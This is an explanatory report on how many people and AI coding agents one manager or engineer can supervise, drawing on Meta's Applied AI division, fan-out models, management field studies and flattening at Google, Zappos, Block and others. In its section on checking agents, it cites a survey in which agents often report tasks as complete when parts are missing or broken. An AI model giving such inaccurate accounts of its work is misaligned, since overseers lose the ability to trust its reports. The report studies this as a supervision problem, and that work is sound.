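Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can give advice but cannot do the work. The least knowledgeable workers then take their questions to the AI. If a company has several levels, workers can try the AI first and go to a human expert only when it fails, which lets the expert support more of them. This case most favours a flat division like Applied AI.

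Ide and Talamàs's model fits overseeing agents better than managing people, so these spans are not predictions about Meta's managers. Ide and Talamàs count both people and AI agents as members of a solver's team, and solvers only solve problems. At Meta, someone who supervises 13 agents may be an individual contributor, and the person who answers a hard technical question may be a senior colleague instead of the manager.

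It also places all knowledge on one scale, so anyone who knows more can solve every problem that someone who knows less can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. In its model, problems require two kinds of knowledge, and a person may be stronger in one and the AI in the other. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. But an agent may also fail at something a fairly junior engineer would find easy, so a company can't assume that only the hardest problems need a human.

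### How many agents one person can check

Garicano's model depends on workers knowing when they are stuck, but AI agents often do not. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who work with coding agents, found that 41% often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often saw output that looked plausible but was wrong. Engineers would miss these failures if they waited for the agents to ask for help, so they have to check work that no one has flagged.

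Researchers who study robots faced this problem long before there were coding agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure they named "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and on how long the operator needs to put it right:

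agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended / time each check takes) + 1

Suppose a coding agent can run for 30 minutes before someone has to look at it, and each check takes 10 minutes. The engineer checks agent A and sets it going again at minute 10. While A runs, the engineer checks B, C and D, finishing at minute 40, just as A needs attention again. One person can therefore run four agents. A fifth would have to wait so long that its performance would become unacceptable. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) works through the same case for robots.

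The next table keeps the 30 minutes fixed and varies the length of the check. It also shows how many agents would run under one manager if every direct report only ran agents.

| Length of each check | Agents per person | Agents beneath a manager of 20 | Agents beneath a manager of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7 | 140 | 350 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 60 | 150 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 40 | 100 |

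No manager could personally oversee 200 agents. Spending 10 minutes a week on each would take 33 hours, on top of the 25 hours already spent in half-hour meetings with 50 engineers. With 20 direct reports and 80 agents, the meetings and oversight would take about 23 hours. That is possible but leaves little time for anything else, so in practice the engineers have to check the agents.

#### Why the real number is probably lower

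Checking code takes time because someone has to understand it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Half of the developers agreed that agents reduced their workload but still rated at least five such tasks very or extremely demanding.

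More capable agents do not necessarily increase the number one person can supervise. If an agent ran for two hours instead of 30 minutes and each check still took 10 minutes, one person could run 13 agents instead of four. But the agent may also produce four times as much code, and if checking it takes 40 minutes, one person can still run only four. Olsen and Goodrich made the same point about robots that could act alone for a long time but needed elaborate instructions first.

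They also gave reasons why checks get longer as the number of robots grows. The operator has to choose which robot to help, which takes longer with more robots, then recall what it was doing, work out a solution and turn that into instructions. Olsen and Goodrich thought that recalling the situation probably limits the number of robots a person can run more than anything else, however capable the robots are. An interface that picks the next robot automatically can save time on the choice but may make the later steps slower, since the operator doesn't know why this robot needs help.

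The time that machines spend waiting for attention lowers the number further. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used a simulation to predict how many drones one operator could control. When they included waiting time, the predicted number fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. Cuts of this size would reduce four coding agents to between one and three, but the comparison is imperfect because a drone may crash while it waits, whereas a coding agent can usually sit idle without much harm.

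Agents that ask questions add to the queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who can answer at most one question at a time. In one example, an agent building a daily sales report asks which time zone defines a business day while another agent also needs an answer. If one agent could have found its answer in the company's files, its question delays the other unnecessarily. Giving an agent more work that it can do without help may make the problem worse, because it can ask early and keep working while it waits, so it loses less time by asking.

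The number also depends on how much the operator trusts the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common versions of the formula predicted too many robots per person. The robot's ability set only an upper limit, and the more people misjudged that ability, the further below the limit they fell. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes, an engineer who checks it every 15 minutes can run two agents instead of four. An engineer who trusts it for an hour leaves it stuck or off course for half that time.

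A person can handle more agents by supervising them in groups, for example by giving one instruction to ten agents and reading a summary of their results. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that an operator who does this sees less of what each agent is doing and has less control over it.

There is no general number for robots or AI agents either. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study of robot search in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, but its own experiments, with large swarms of very simple robots, included tasks with no such plateau. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies span of control to AI agents and says that the right number depends on the goal and the field, and that sensitive work justifies closer and more expensive oversight.

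#### Running more agents by checking less

An engineer can always run more agents by shortening the checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. When a company exceeds this limit for long, people keep approving outputs without properly reviewing them.

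In six hours, the engineer with four agents can make 36 checks of 10 minutes each. If one output in ten contains an error and a 10-minute check catches 90% of errors, about 0.4 of the 3.6 errors a day get through. Moving to seven agents and five-minute checks doubles the output to 72 a day, with 7.2 errors. If the shorter checks catch only 70% of errors, about 2.2 a day get through, six times as many as before.

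These rates are invented, but they show why a manager may not notice the problem. The engineer now catches about five errors a day instead of three, so anyone who looks only at output and errors caught would think the checking had improved. The missed errors appear later, perhaps in another team's work.

### What the models leave out

The formulas treat supervision as a limited number of hours that are used up by answering questions and checking work. Much of what a manager of people does is hard to describe this way.

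Coaching is the clearest omission from the model that Ide and Talamàs use. Each person's knowledge is fixed in the model, so when a manager answers a question, the problem is solved but the person who asked learns nothing. In a real team, an engineer who understands the answer may not need to ask again. If coaching cut the share of problems passed up from 20% to 15%, the manager of 50 in the earlier example would get back 10 hours a week. But those hours come back months after the manager spends time coaching, and a manager who already spends 40 hours a week on questions has no time to start.

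Coaching also affects how well a company can oversee agents later. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), when AI labour is cheap, checking its work becomes the scarce resource, and one very capable expert may be able to direct many agents. But people become experts partly by doing junior work. If agents take over that work and nobody trains the juniors in some other way, the company gains output now but later runs short of capable reviewers. Spicer worries that managers with 50 direct reports would overlook junior staff, which could lead to the same shortage.

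The models also leave out motivation. Ide and Talamàs assume that everyone can see exactly how much each person knows and that people take the best-paid work, so nobody has to judge performance or persuade anyone to stay. A resentful engineer who has stopped trying might send up no questions. Under the formula, a team of such engineers would look easy to manage and could justify an even wider span. These models could not have predicted the low morale that was one of the main complaints in Applied AI.

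The formulas also leave out accountability. *Flow-by-Flow* places responsibility for errors on the human reviewers or on the organization that uses the AI, so neither can blame the software. The company must still decide how to divide the blame between the engineer who approved a faulty change and the manager who set the deadline and encouraged everyone to run seven agents. A manager of 50 engineers would also need time to find out which of them check carefully, and none of the formulas includes that time.

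## Field studies and surveys of teams with more or fewer managers

The formulas leave out coaching and motivation, which can both affect how much people produce. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) measured the effect at a large service company whose computers timed workers' transactions with customers. The records covered 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between June 2006 and May 2010.

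### What a good boss adds

An average team at the company had nine workers and one boss. A worker handled about 10 transactions an hour. The work was repetitive, and team members had little need to interact. Bosses mostly taught and motivated people, and generally did not hire staff or assign tasks.

Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so Lazear and colleagues could measure what each boss contributed. They compared workers' speed under different bosses across the company, allowing for each worker's ability and experience. The boss is the more likely reason when dozens of workers speed up after joining that boss and slow down after leaving, whereas a single worker who speeds up may just be gaining experience.

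Bosses differed a great deal in their effect on output. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the total output of a nine-worker team by about 12 transactions an hour, slightly more than adding another worker would have. The gain per worker was little more than one transaction an hour. Workers were also less likely to quit under a good boss, with a departure rate about 12% lower under a boss one standard deviation above the average.

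At this company, the advantage of having had a better boss faded after the worker left that boss. About a third of it remained after six months and a quarter after a year.

The company might have given its best workers to its best bosses, which would make those bosses look better than they were. Lazear and colleagues tested for this with new hires, whom the company placed more or less at random, wherever a team had a vacancy. They estimated each boss's quality using only experienced workers, then used that estimate to predict the new hires' output. For every extra transaction predicted, the new hires completed 0.7 to 0.8, so most of the difference between bosses seems to be real.

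They had weaker evidence for the value of having a boss at all, because every team had one. To estimate it, they assumed that a boss near the bottom of the range adds as much as one of the best workers produces. On that assumption, the average boss adds 18 transactions an hour to a team of nine, about 1.75 times what an average worker produces. The company told them bosses earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers, so the average boss was worth roughly their salary.

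#### What happens when the team grows

Lazear and colleagues also estimated how a boss's help thins out in a larger team. If the help worked like a lecture, each person would get the same benefit however many others were in the room. If it worked like private tutoring, doubling the team would halve each person's benefit. The estimate fell in between:

benefit per worker = boss's quality / (team size)^0.3

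By this formula, each worker benefits about a fifth less from the same boss in a team of 20 than in a team of nine, and about 40% less in a team of 50. The time the boss has for each person falls much faster, by 82% between nine and 50. A manager of a large team still helps everyone at once by explaining a new procedure well or setting a good pace.

This is a point in favour of wide spans, although the average team in the data had nine workers, far fewer than 50. The formula describes teaching and encouragement but not settling priorities between colleagues, because these workers had none to settle.

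### Creativity and profit in game studios

Priorities matter more when people are building one product together. In *The myth of the flat start-up*, Lee (2022) compared many video game start-ups by how novel their products were and whether they made money. Studios with flatter hierarchies made more novel games but did worse commercially. Adding a few levels of managers substantially helped a studio sell its games and survive, at what Lee called a "potentially marginal cost of creativity".

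He argues that too few managers have to give too much direction, and their staff then drift into power struggles or explore ideas that never become a finished game. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Startups Need Hierarchical Structure*, he described employees competing for projects and taking on work they could not complete. Men, who were usually the majority, tended to gain influence when nobody was in charge and to keep the most promising projects for themselves. Successful companies that began flat usually started adding levels of management when they reached 20 or 30 employees.

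But founders choose how to organize their studios, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of managers from the reasons for hiring them. A studio may hire managers after its game becomes popular, because it then has more money and more work. Founders who care most about original games may also prefer flat teams and accept lower profits.

Lee's better-controlled evidence is about recruitment. In a field experiment with 8,000 job candidates, he and his co-authors found that advertising a flat structure reduced women's share of applicants by 25%. This has little bearing on Applied AI, which Meta filled mainly by transferring its own staff, but it would matter to a company hiring for a flat division.

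### What large companies did when they flattened

Large American companies were removing layers of management long before they had AI. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2003) found that, over time, more people reported directly to the chief executive and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads. More division heads also became company officers. Those who moved closer to the top received higher pay and larger long-term incentives, which suggests that their jobs had really changed.

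Competition was one reason companies cut layers of management. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf (2008) used trade liberalization to study how large American companies responded to greater competition between 1986 and 1999. The companies removed positions between the chief executive and division managers and had more people report directly to the chief executive. At the same time, they tied more of the division managers' pay to performance.

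It is less clear whether flattening moved decisions downwards. Rajan and Wulf interpreted the promotions as delegation, but a chief executive with more direct reports also has more chances to intervene. Wulf argued in *The flattened firm* (2012) that flattening can leave more control at the top. In his 2023 memo, Zuckerberg counted direct contact with senior people as an advantage of flattening.

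All three papers are about the top of the hierarchy. Division heads who report to the chief executive already run large organizations and have managers under them. An engineer who has just moved to unfamiliar work needs more help, so an increase in the chief executive's direct reports is weak evidence about whether 50 engineers can share a manager.

### Software that replaces some management

The best evidence for flattening comes from studies of companies or programmers that got better tools. Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam followed American public companies from 2010 to 2019 in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*. Managerial intensity, roughly the share of managers in the workforce, fell 3% at companies that adopted software for organizing shared work. These companies also asked for skills linked to decentralized work 5–7% more often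 in job advertisements for non-managers.

The software seems to have let employees do some of the coordinating themselves. The result held under several alternative measures, but the effect was small. A company with 100 managers would have ended up with about 97, whereas going from 10 direct reports per manager to 50 would mean removing 80 of the 100.

#### The GitHub Copilot study

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied AI more directly. It looked at maintainers, who run open-source software projects whose code anyone may use and improve. Successful maintainers often have less time to program because users send them questions, bug reports and proposed changes.

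GitHub, the website that hosts most of these projects, began selling an AI coding assistant called Copilot to the public in June 2022. It gave Copilot for free to maintainers of its most important projects, which it chose with a secret ranking. Maintainers whose projects ranked just below the cutoff had to pay $10 a month after a trial.

That cut-off created a natural experiment. Maintainers just inside it should be much like those just outside, apart from the free access, and nobody could aim for a ranking whose criteria were secret. If the two groups work differently, the free access is the likely reason. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is much more convincing than comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not, since keen programmers may be the first to try a new tool.

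Hoffmann and colleagues followed 187,489 developers for two years, including about 50,000 maintainers of top projects. Those with free access to an AI coding assistant spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on project management. They worked more independently and explored more new projects. The shift was larger among less able developers and lasted the full two years. The researchers concluded that AI could flatten hierarchies in other kinds of knowledge work.

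The cut-off makes a good case that Copilot changed how people worked. It's a longer step from there to fewer managers.

The main measure was a share of activity, and a falling share alone can't show that a project needs less management. The average maintainer began with about 44% coding and 37% project management. If Copilot let someone with this mix go from 100 activities to 120 by adding only coding, project management would fall from 37% to 31% of the total, even though they did as much of it as before.

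Project management here included planning, answering users and reviewing code that other people had proposed. Part of the decline could therefore mean that maintainers checked less of other people's work, and such checking is closer to overseeing agents than to managing people. Less checking would be a warning sign for a company that relies on AI-generated code.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested a version of Copilot that used a GPT-3 series model to suggest code as a programmer typed. Only 16% of the top maintainers used it at any point in the first year. Today's agents can write a whole change by themselves, which someone then has to check, so they could shift the balance of work back towards reviewing. Two of the five researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, and GitHub helped fund the work.

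#### Newer work on AI and layers

Two recent models have different implications for how soon companies should act on results like these. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), AI can reduce the number of management layers a company needs, leaving the remaining managers with more direct reports. This holds only if the company gets as much work done without the layer it removed.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* describes managers' spans shrinking before they widen, and argues against removing layers in anticipation of wider spans. Early AI can send more exceptions and quality problems to experts, and a company that has already cut those experts creates a bottleneck. Meta similarly widened spans before its agents could do what it had hoped. But Applied AI's managers were not necessarily the experts who handled the exceptions.

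Managers can also affect whether staff use AI. In an American survey in early 2026, Gallup found that, apart from how well AI was integrated into the workplace, the strongest predictor of its use was whether an employee's manager championed it. A company that removes managers because it expects AI to replace their work may therefore slow the AI adoption it is relying on.

### Gallup's figures on spans and engagement

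Harter's *Span of Control* (Gallup, January 2026) reports that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. The average has grown by nearly 50% since Gallup first measured it in 2013. Teams of 25 or more account for much of the latest increase, so most managers have seen much less change.

The median manager still has only five or six direct reports. Two-thirds have fewer than 10, and 13% have 25 or more. More than a quarter of employees are on those large teams, because 100 managers with an average of 12.1 direct reports have 1,210 in total, and the 13 largest teams account for at least 325 of them. Having 50 direct reports is unusual for a manager, but a team that size would be less unfamiliar to employees than the median suggests.

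Harter links the number of people a manager oversees to engagement, Gallup's survey measure of how involved people are in their work. An analysis of 92,252 teams in 104 organizations found that among teams of up to 19 people, the more engaged ones were more productive and lost fewer staff. In teams of 20 or more, the link between engagement and both productivity and turnover varied by industry, so results in very large teams seem to depend more on the kind of work they do.

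Nearly all the managers did some work besides managing, and this other work took up 40% of the typical manager's time. Managers who spent less than 40% of their time on it were more engaged than average, however many people they managed. Engagement was lower among those who spent more, and the gap was larger for those with more people under them.

Weekly meetings with each employee are hard to fit in at a company that wants its managers to write code. A manager who spends 40% of a 40-hour week programming has 24 hours left, but half-hour meetings with 50 people would take 25. Harter says that 15 minutes each can be enough, which would reduce the total to 12.5 hours.

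Those conversations had the strongest link with engagement. Across 44,025 survey responses, about 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, compared with about 25% of the rest. The result was similar in small and large teams. Harter concludes that communication matters more than the number of direct reports, and that talented managers can lead large teams.

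#### Why these figures can't give the right span

The feedback result compares only people who received equally good feedback, so it doesn't measure any harm a wide span does by making that feedback rarer. Suppose that 60% of employees in teams of eight get meaningful weekly feedback, but only 20% do in teams of 50. With Gallup's engagement rates, 52% of people in the small teams would be engaged, compared with 34% in the large ones. Someone who compared only the employees with good feedback would find no difference between the teams.

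The causation could also run the other way, since an employee who enjoys the job may be more inclined to call a short chat with the manager meaningful. Both answers also come from the same person, so a good or bad week could raise or lower both.

Companies also don't assign large teams at random. They may give them to their best managers or to groups whose work is simple, which would make large teams look safer than they are. They may also enlarge teams while cutting costs and laying people off, which would make large teams look more harmful than they are. Lazear and colleagues found almost no relationship between a boss's quality and team size, so companies don't always give better managers larger teams, but the study covered only one employer.

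Gallup also sells tools for selecting and training managers, and Harter's article recommends them, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that talent matters more than span. However, the evidence from the service company also shows large differences between managers.

### How far the findings apply to Applied AI

Writing coding puzzles is more like the work at the service company than like making a game. Lazear and colleagues illustrate that kind of job with people who score school tests on computers. The scorers sit in a large room, each scoring separate essays, while software times them and other people check their work. Their boss sits with them to teach and encourage them. An engineer producing training data also works on separate items and may need the same kind of help at first.

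On that comparison, the formula for larger teams gives a rough estimate that each engineer would produce 4% more if Meta lowered the span from 50 to 20. If the 195 extra managers all came from the division's own individual contributors, about 6,300 contributors would remain. Their extra output would equal that of about 250 people, but the division would lose the output of the 195 who became managers. The net gain is small and could easily disappear if the assumptions are slightly off.

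The calculation measures only speed, though, and training data must also be good to be useful. An engineer could double the number of puzzles by writing easy ones that teach a model nothing. A service company can see within minutes that a transaction is finished, whereas the value of a puzzle may be clear only after a model has been trained on it. This makes the judgment of a manager, or at least of a senior colleague who reviews the work, more valuable.

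The engineers also got their jobs differently from the workers in these studies. Copilot gave maintainers more freedom to pursue projects they had chosen, while many people in Applied AI had been moved to work they disliked. The lower departure rates at the service company suggest that a good manager may help to keep such people, but no study here tested what a manager can do about a compulsory transfer.

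Lee's results are more relevant to the engineers who put models into products. These engineers have to agree on priorities with one another and with other teams, and a group of 50 is well above the size at which successful flat start-ups usually add managers. But those start-ups often had no managers at all, while Applied AI had some and was part of a hierarchical company.

In these studies, managers affect output, profits or morale, and the effect depends on the manager and the work. The findings support having fewer managers where tasks are separate or tools have taken over some of the coordination. None of the studies isolates the effect of giving one manager 50 engineers instead of 20. Meta could learn more about this by reducing the number of people per manager in some randomly chosen units before others, then comparing departures and the quality of the data. Even breaking down its existing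 staff survey by the number of people per manager would be more informative than the company-wide fall in favourable responses.

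## Other companies that removed managers

Google removed its engineering managers in 2002, and the online shoe shop Zappos began removing all its managers in 2013. Both later brought managers back, and AI agents played no part in either case. Block, Coinbase and Amazon have cut layers of management more recently, and Block and Coinbase cited AI as a reason.

### Google's few months without engineering managers

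Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, removed engineering managers in the hope that ideas would develop faster and the company would feel more like graduate school. According to Garvin's *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (2013), they gave up within a few months because too many people were going straight to Page with questions about expense reports and conflicts between colleagues.

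These problems differed from the hard technical questions in Garicano's model. An engineer with an expense claim needs someone with the authority to approve it, not someone who knows more. Software could now process many of the claims, but an AI assistant that made the engineers better at programming would not have settled their quarrels.

As the company grew, the founders found that managers were also useful for explaining strategy, helping people choose priorities and developing careers.

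#### Project Oxygen

Many Google engineers still doubted that managers were worth having. In 2009 the company's personnel analysts began a research project called Project Oxygen, in which they tried and failed to prove that managers don't matter.

Google's analysts started with exit interviews. People who disliked their managers were somewhat more likely to leave, but few people left Google, and the analysts could not tell from the interviews whether managers had caused the departures. They then used staff surveys and performance reviews to compare the top and bottom quarters of managers. Even the low scorers were doing fairly well, but in 2008 the high scorers' teams had lost fewer people. Whether employees stayed depended more on the quality of their manager than on their seniority, performance or promotions.

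To learn what the better managers did, the analysts held double-blind interviews and read thousands of comments from surveys and reviews. They identified eight behaviours, including coaching, not micromanaging, showing concern for people's wellbeing and helping with careers. Only one of the eight was about technical skill. Google later expanded the list to ten, according to O'Reilly's *Effective Management Behaviors*.

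Google then surveyed employees about their managers and offered training based on the results. Between 2010 and 2012 the median favourable score rose from 83% to 88%, and the lowest-scoring managers improved most. Some of their improvement would probably have happened anyway, because unusually bad scores tend to move closer to the average next time. Garvin also doesn't describe a comparison group of managers who went without the surveys and training.

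Like the service-company study by Lazear and colleagues, Project Oxygen compares better managers with worse ones, so it can't measure what happens without any. Google's only evidence on that comes from its few months without managers in 2002.

#### Thirty engineers per manager

Google remained fairly flat after its managers returned, and some of its staff thought this worked well. In 2013 its engineering managers often had 30 direct reports. Eric Flatt, a software engineer, told Garvin that this was deliberate, since a manager with 30 people can't meddle much and has to concentrate on creating good conditions for them.

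Google gave some engineering managers very large teams, but most of the company was less flat. It had about 37,000 employees and 6,100 managers, directors and vice presidents, or about six direct reports per manager on average.

Google also chose its engineers carefully for initiative. Eric Clayberg, who won a company award for managing software engineers there, had worried that the flat structure would make it hard to get people promoted. He learned other ways to help them develop, which took between a third and half of his time. Half of a 40-hour week is enough for 40 minutes with each of 30 people, or 24 minutes with each of 50.

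So having 30 people report to one manager may suit experienced engineers who wanted the job and whose manager spends a lot of time on their careers. Meta gave managers in Applied AI even larger teams, made up largely of people it had moved there without asking them.

### Zappos

Zappos, which Amazon owns, adopted holacracy, a system that replaces managers and job titles with roles in self-governing teams called circles. Tony Hsieh, its chief executive, had noticed that cities become more productive per resident as they grow, while companies become less productive per employee. He wanted Zappos to run more like a city, Quartz reported.

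In March 2015 Hsieh told employees to commit to the system or leave with a generous payment. By May, 210 people, or 14% of the staff, had taken the money, including 20 managers, according to Business Insider's *7% of Zappos managers quit after recent CEO ultimatum*. Those figures imply that Zappos had roughly 1,500 employees and 285 managers, or about one manager for every five employees. It therefore had many management jobs to cut, and 93% of the managers stayed on in new roles.

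The share who took the buyout later rose to 18%, and Total Retail reported that Zappos lost nearly a third of its employees in all, including many of the longest-serving. Zappos also adopted a second management philosophy, called "teal", during the same period, so holacracy was not the only major change.

John Bunch, who helped lead Zappos's switch to holacracy, acknowledged "big challenges" in the company's business metrics and said it needed to turn employees' attention back to customers. Critics often say holacracy makes people focus on the company's internal workings. Zappos had changed its strategy by March 2017, about four years after it began introducing the system. It also dropped the rigid meetings and brought back managers, though it's unclear when they returned.

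Zappos kept the circles rather than going back to an ordinary hierarchy, and turned teams into small internal businesses that sell services to one another at market rates. Teams had previously asked a finance committee for an annual budget. Now a team that built websites would earn its budget from the colleagues who wanted one, and would run short of money if nobody did. Prices therefore determined some of the priorities that managers set at other companies.

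### Block

Block, the payments company that runs Square and Cash App, thinks AI can succeed where Zappos failed. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. He told shareholders that a much smaller team using Block's AI tools could "do more and do it better", Fortune (2026) reported. Block's share price rose by about a quarter in after-hours trading.

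Dorsey explained the new structure a month later in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha, an investor who sits on Block's board. They argue that companies have layers of managers because information has to travel through people, and each person can manage only a few others. They think large companies that tried to do without hierarchy went back to it because they had no other way to move information.

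Block's employees work remotely and record most of what they do. AI would use their code, plans, decisions and discussions to maintain a "world model", an up-to-date picture of who is building what and what is stuck. Employees would consult this picture instead of waiting for a manager to pass on the news. The plan has three roles:

- individual contributors, who build and run the systems
- directly responsible individuals, who own a problem, such as merchants leaving, for perhaps 90 days and can draw on several teams to solve it
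- player-coaches, who do technical work and also help the people around them develop

The plan splits up a manager's job. AI passes on information, the directly responsible individuals set priorities, and the player-coaches look after people. If one person is trying to keep merchants and another is trying to reduce fraud, both may want the same three engineers in the same week, and each supposedly has full authority to take them. The world model might show the clash immediately, but Dorsey and Botha don't explain who would decide who gets the engineers, or who sets performance ratings. They also don't limit the number of people per player-coach, which matters because Gallup found that managers with a lot of other work were less engaged, especially if they had large teams.

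#### Block's results so far

Block reported gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing a service) of $1 million per employee in 2025 and expected it to reach about $2 million in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of that doubling comes from having fewer employees. With 40% fewer people and no growth, $1 million per employee becomes $1.67 million. The 18% growth that Block forecast raises it to $1.97 million. Any company that cut as many people and grew at that rate would report the same improvement, whatever it did with its managers.

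Block's gross profit growth slowed slightly, from 24% in the last quarter of 2025, before the cuts, to 22% in the third quarter of 2026. Block also reported that each developer had become 40% more productive since September 2025, but most of that period came before the layoffs and the new structure.

In August 2026, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could copy the strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). He may be right about the speed, but he was describing the results of his own decision.

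Block cut more jobs on 4 November, including in customer and risk operations, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, a secondhand account of a Business Insider report. In February, Dorsey had defended one very large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Block told staff that some reporting lines would change, but there is no report of it restoring a layer of managers.

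AI may also explain less of the original cut than Dorsey said. Block employed 13,000 people in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that the company had grown much faster than its business. It could probably have managed with fewer people even without better software. Amrita Ahuja, its chief financial and operating officer, has denied that the layoffs were about bloat.

*Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in October that Ahuja expects AI agents to appear on company organization charts, with employees responsible for training and deploying them. She said agents, like people, need context and clear goals. A chart like that would make it easy to confuse overseeing agents with managing people, because an engineer with 12 agents listed underneath might look like a manager but have no one to coach.

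### Coinbase and Amazon

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a similar change in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company cut 14% of its staff, about 700 people, partly because of a downturn in crypto. Chief executive Brian Armstrong wanted to replace "pure managers" with player-coaches and to have no more than five layers below the top, according to LeadDev.

Coinbase's limit of five layers didn't require very large teams. The layoff figures imply that about 4,300 people remained. They would fit into five layers if every manager had just over five direct reports, which is fewer than the benchmark of seven.

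According to Fortune (2026), the company also planned small teams that rely on AI, including some in which one person would direct agents doing the work of engineers, designers and product managers. That person would have no teammates to coordinate with but would have a lot of output to check.

Armstrong described the plan as "rebuilding Coinbase as an intelligence, with humans around the edge aligning it". Dorsey and Botha had used nearly the same language about Block five weeks earlier. Coinbase may have adopted a fashionable idea from Block before anyone knew whether it worked, so the two cases shouldn't count as independent evidence for it.

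Amazon began flattening its management earlier and gave different reasons. In September 2024, chief executive Andy Jassy set a target of at least 15% more individual contributors per manager by the end of March 2025. A unit with seven individual contributors per manager would need about eight to meet it. Fortune (2025) reported that Jassy complained about meetings held to prepare for other meetings, and said in March that Amazon had already beaten the target.

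In October 2025 Amazon cut 14,000 jobs, mostly held by middle managers. CEO Andy Jassy said the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and blamed culture, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) reported that the company cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, again to reduce organizational layers.

Jassy predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce, but the company's leaders did not cite AI as a reason for either round of cuts, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. AI may still have influenced the cuts, but Jassy had set the target for fewer managers nine months before the prediction, so Amazon evidently had other reasons for wanting fewer of them. LeadDev still included Amazon in a list of recent layoffs when it described companies linking job cuts to AI.

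### How Meta compares

Meta's partial reversal looks much like the older ones. At Google, questions piled up on one person, as Stanier warned could happen to a manager with 50 direct reports. At Zappos, many employees left and the company had to work out again how to set priorities. Both companies changed course without a disappointing AI project, and both kept some of the flatter structure, as Meta would with 20 direct reports per manager.

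AI may have encouraged Meta to flatten its structure so far. Amazon, which didn't cite AI, aimed to raise its ratio of workers to managers by 15%, while Meta went to about seven times the usual benchmark in Applied AI. But Zappos had abolished managers altogether without AI, so a confident chief executive may be enough to bring about such a change. Spicer told Zillman that companies alternate between tight and loose structures, and that flat ones are more popular when the economy is good.

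It is too early to tell whether companies using AI will avoid a reversal. Zappos took about four years to change course, and Block had been working under its new plan for only about eight months by December 2026. A retreat at Block could also be hard to see from outside, because its player-coaches might gradually write less code until they were doing the same job as ordinary managers under a different title.

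The cases that reach the news are not a fair sample. Quartz reported that several hundred organizations were using holacracy, but named only a few. Nobody can tell how often flat companies bring managers back by looking at Zappos alone, without knowing what happened at the other companies. Reporters have little to write about when a small firm runs happily without managers for ten years, and they may also miss a firm that quietly reappoints them.

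Layoffs and buyouts make most of the cases harder to interpret. They save money immediately and frighten or anger the people who stay, so profits can rise and morale can fall even if the number of people per manager makes no difference. Google's 2002 experiment is the exception, because Garvin mentions no layoffs alongside it, so the lack of managers is the most likely cause of its failure. But Google was only a few years old and had removed its engineering managers entirely, while Applied AI still had one manager for every 50 people.

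## What records of AI agents at work show about supervision

By June 2026, changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% from a year earlier, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%. Major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, had risen 40%, and employees were spending 70% more time dealing with them. Reuters obtained the internal posts containing these figures for its August investigation of Project OT, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. Meta declined to comment on the figures, according to The Next Web.

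### How bad Meta's figures are

Suppose that in the earlier year Meta made 100 code changes, released 100 features and had 100 major incidents, each taking ten hours to resolve. A year later it would have made 320 changes, released 136 features and had 140 incidents. Those incidents would have taken 1,700 hours to resolve, or about 12 hours each.

The number of incidents per code change therefore fell by more than half. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents write safer code than people do, because agents may split their work into more and smaller changes, each with less to go wrong. Incidents per feature hardly changed, from 1 to about 1.03, because Meta released about a third more features and had about a third more incidents.

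The extra time per incident is harder to dismiss. The incidents may have been more serious, or engineers may have struggled to repair code that an agent had written. The people who knew the systems best may also have left.

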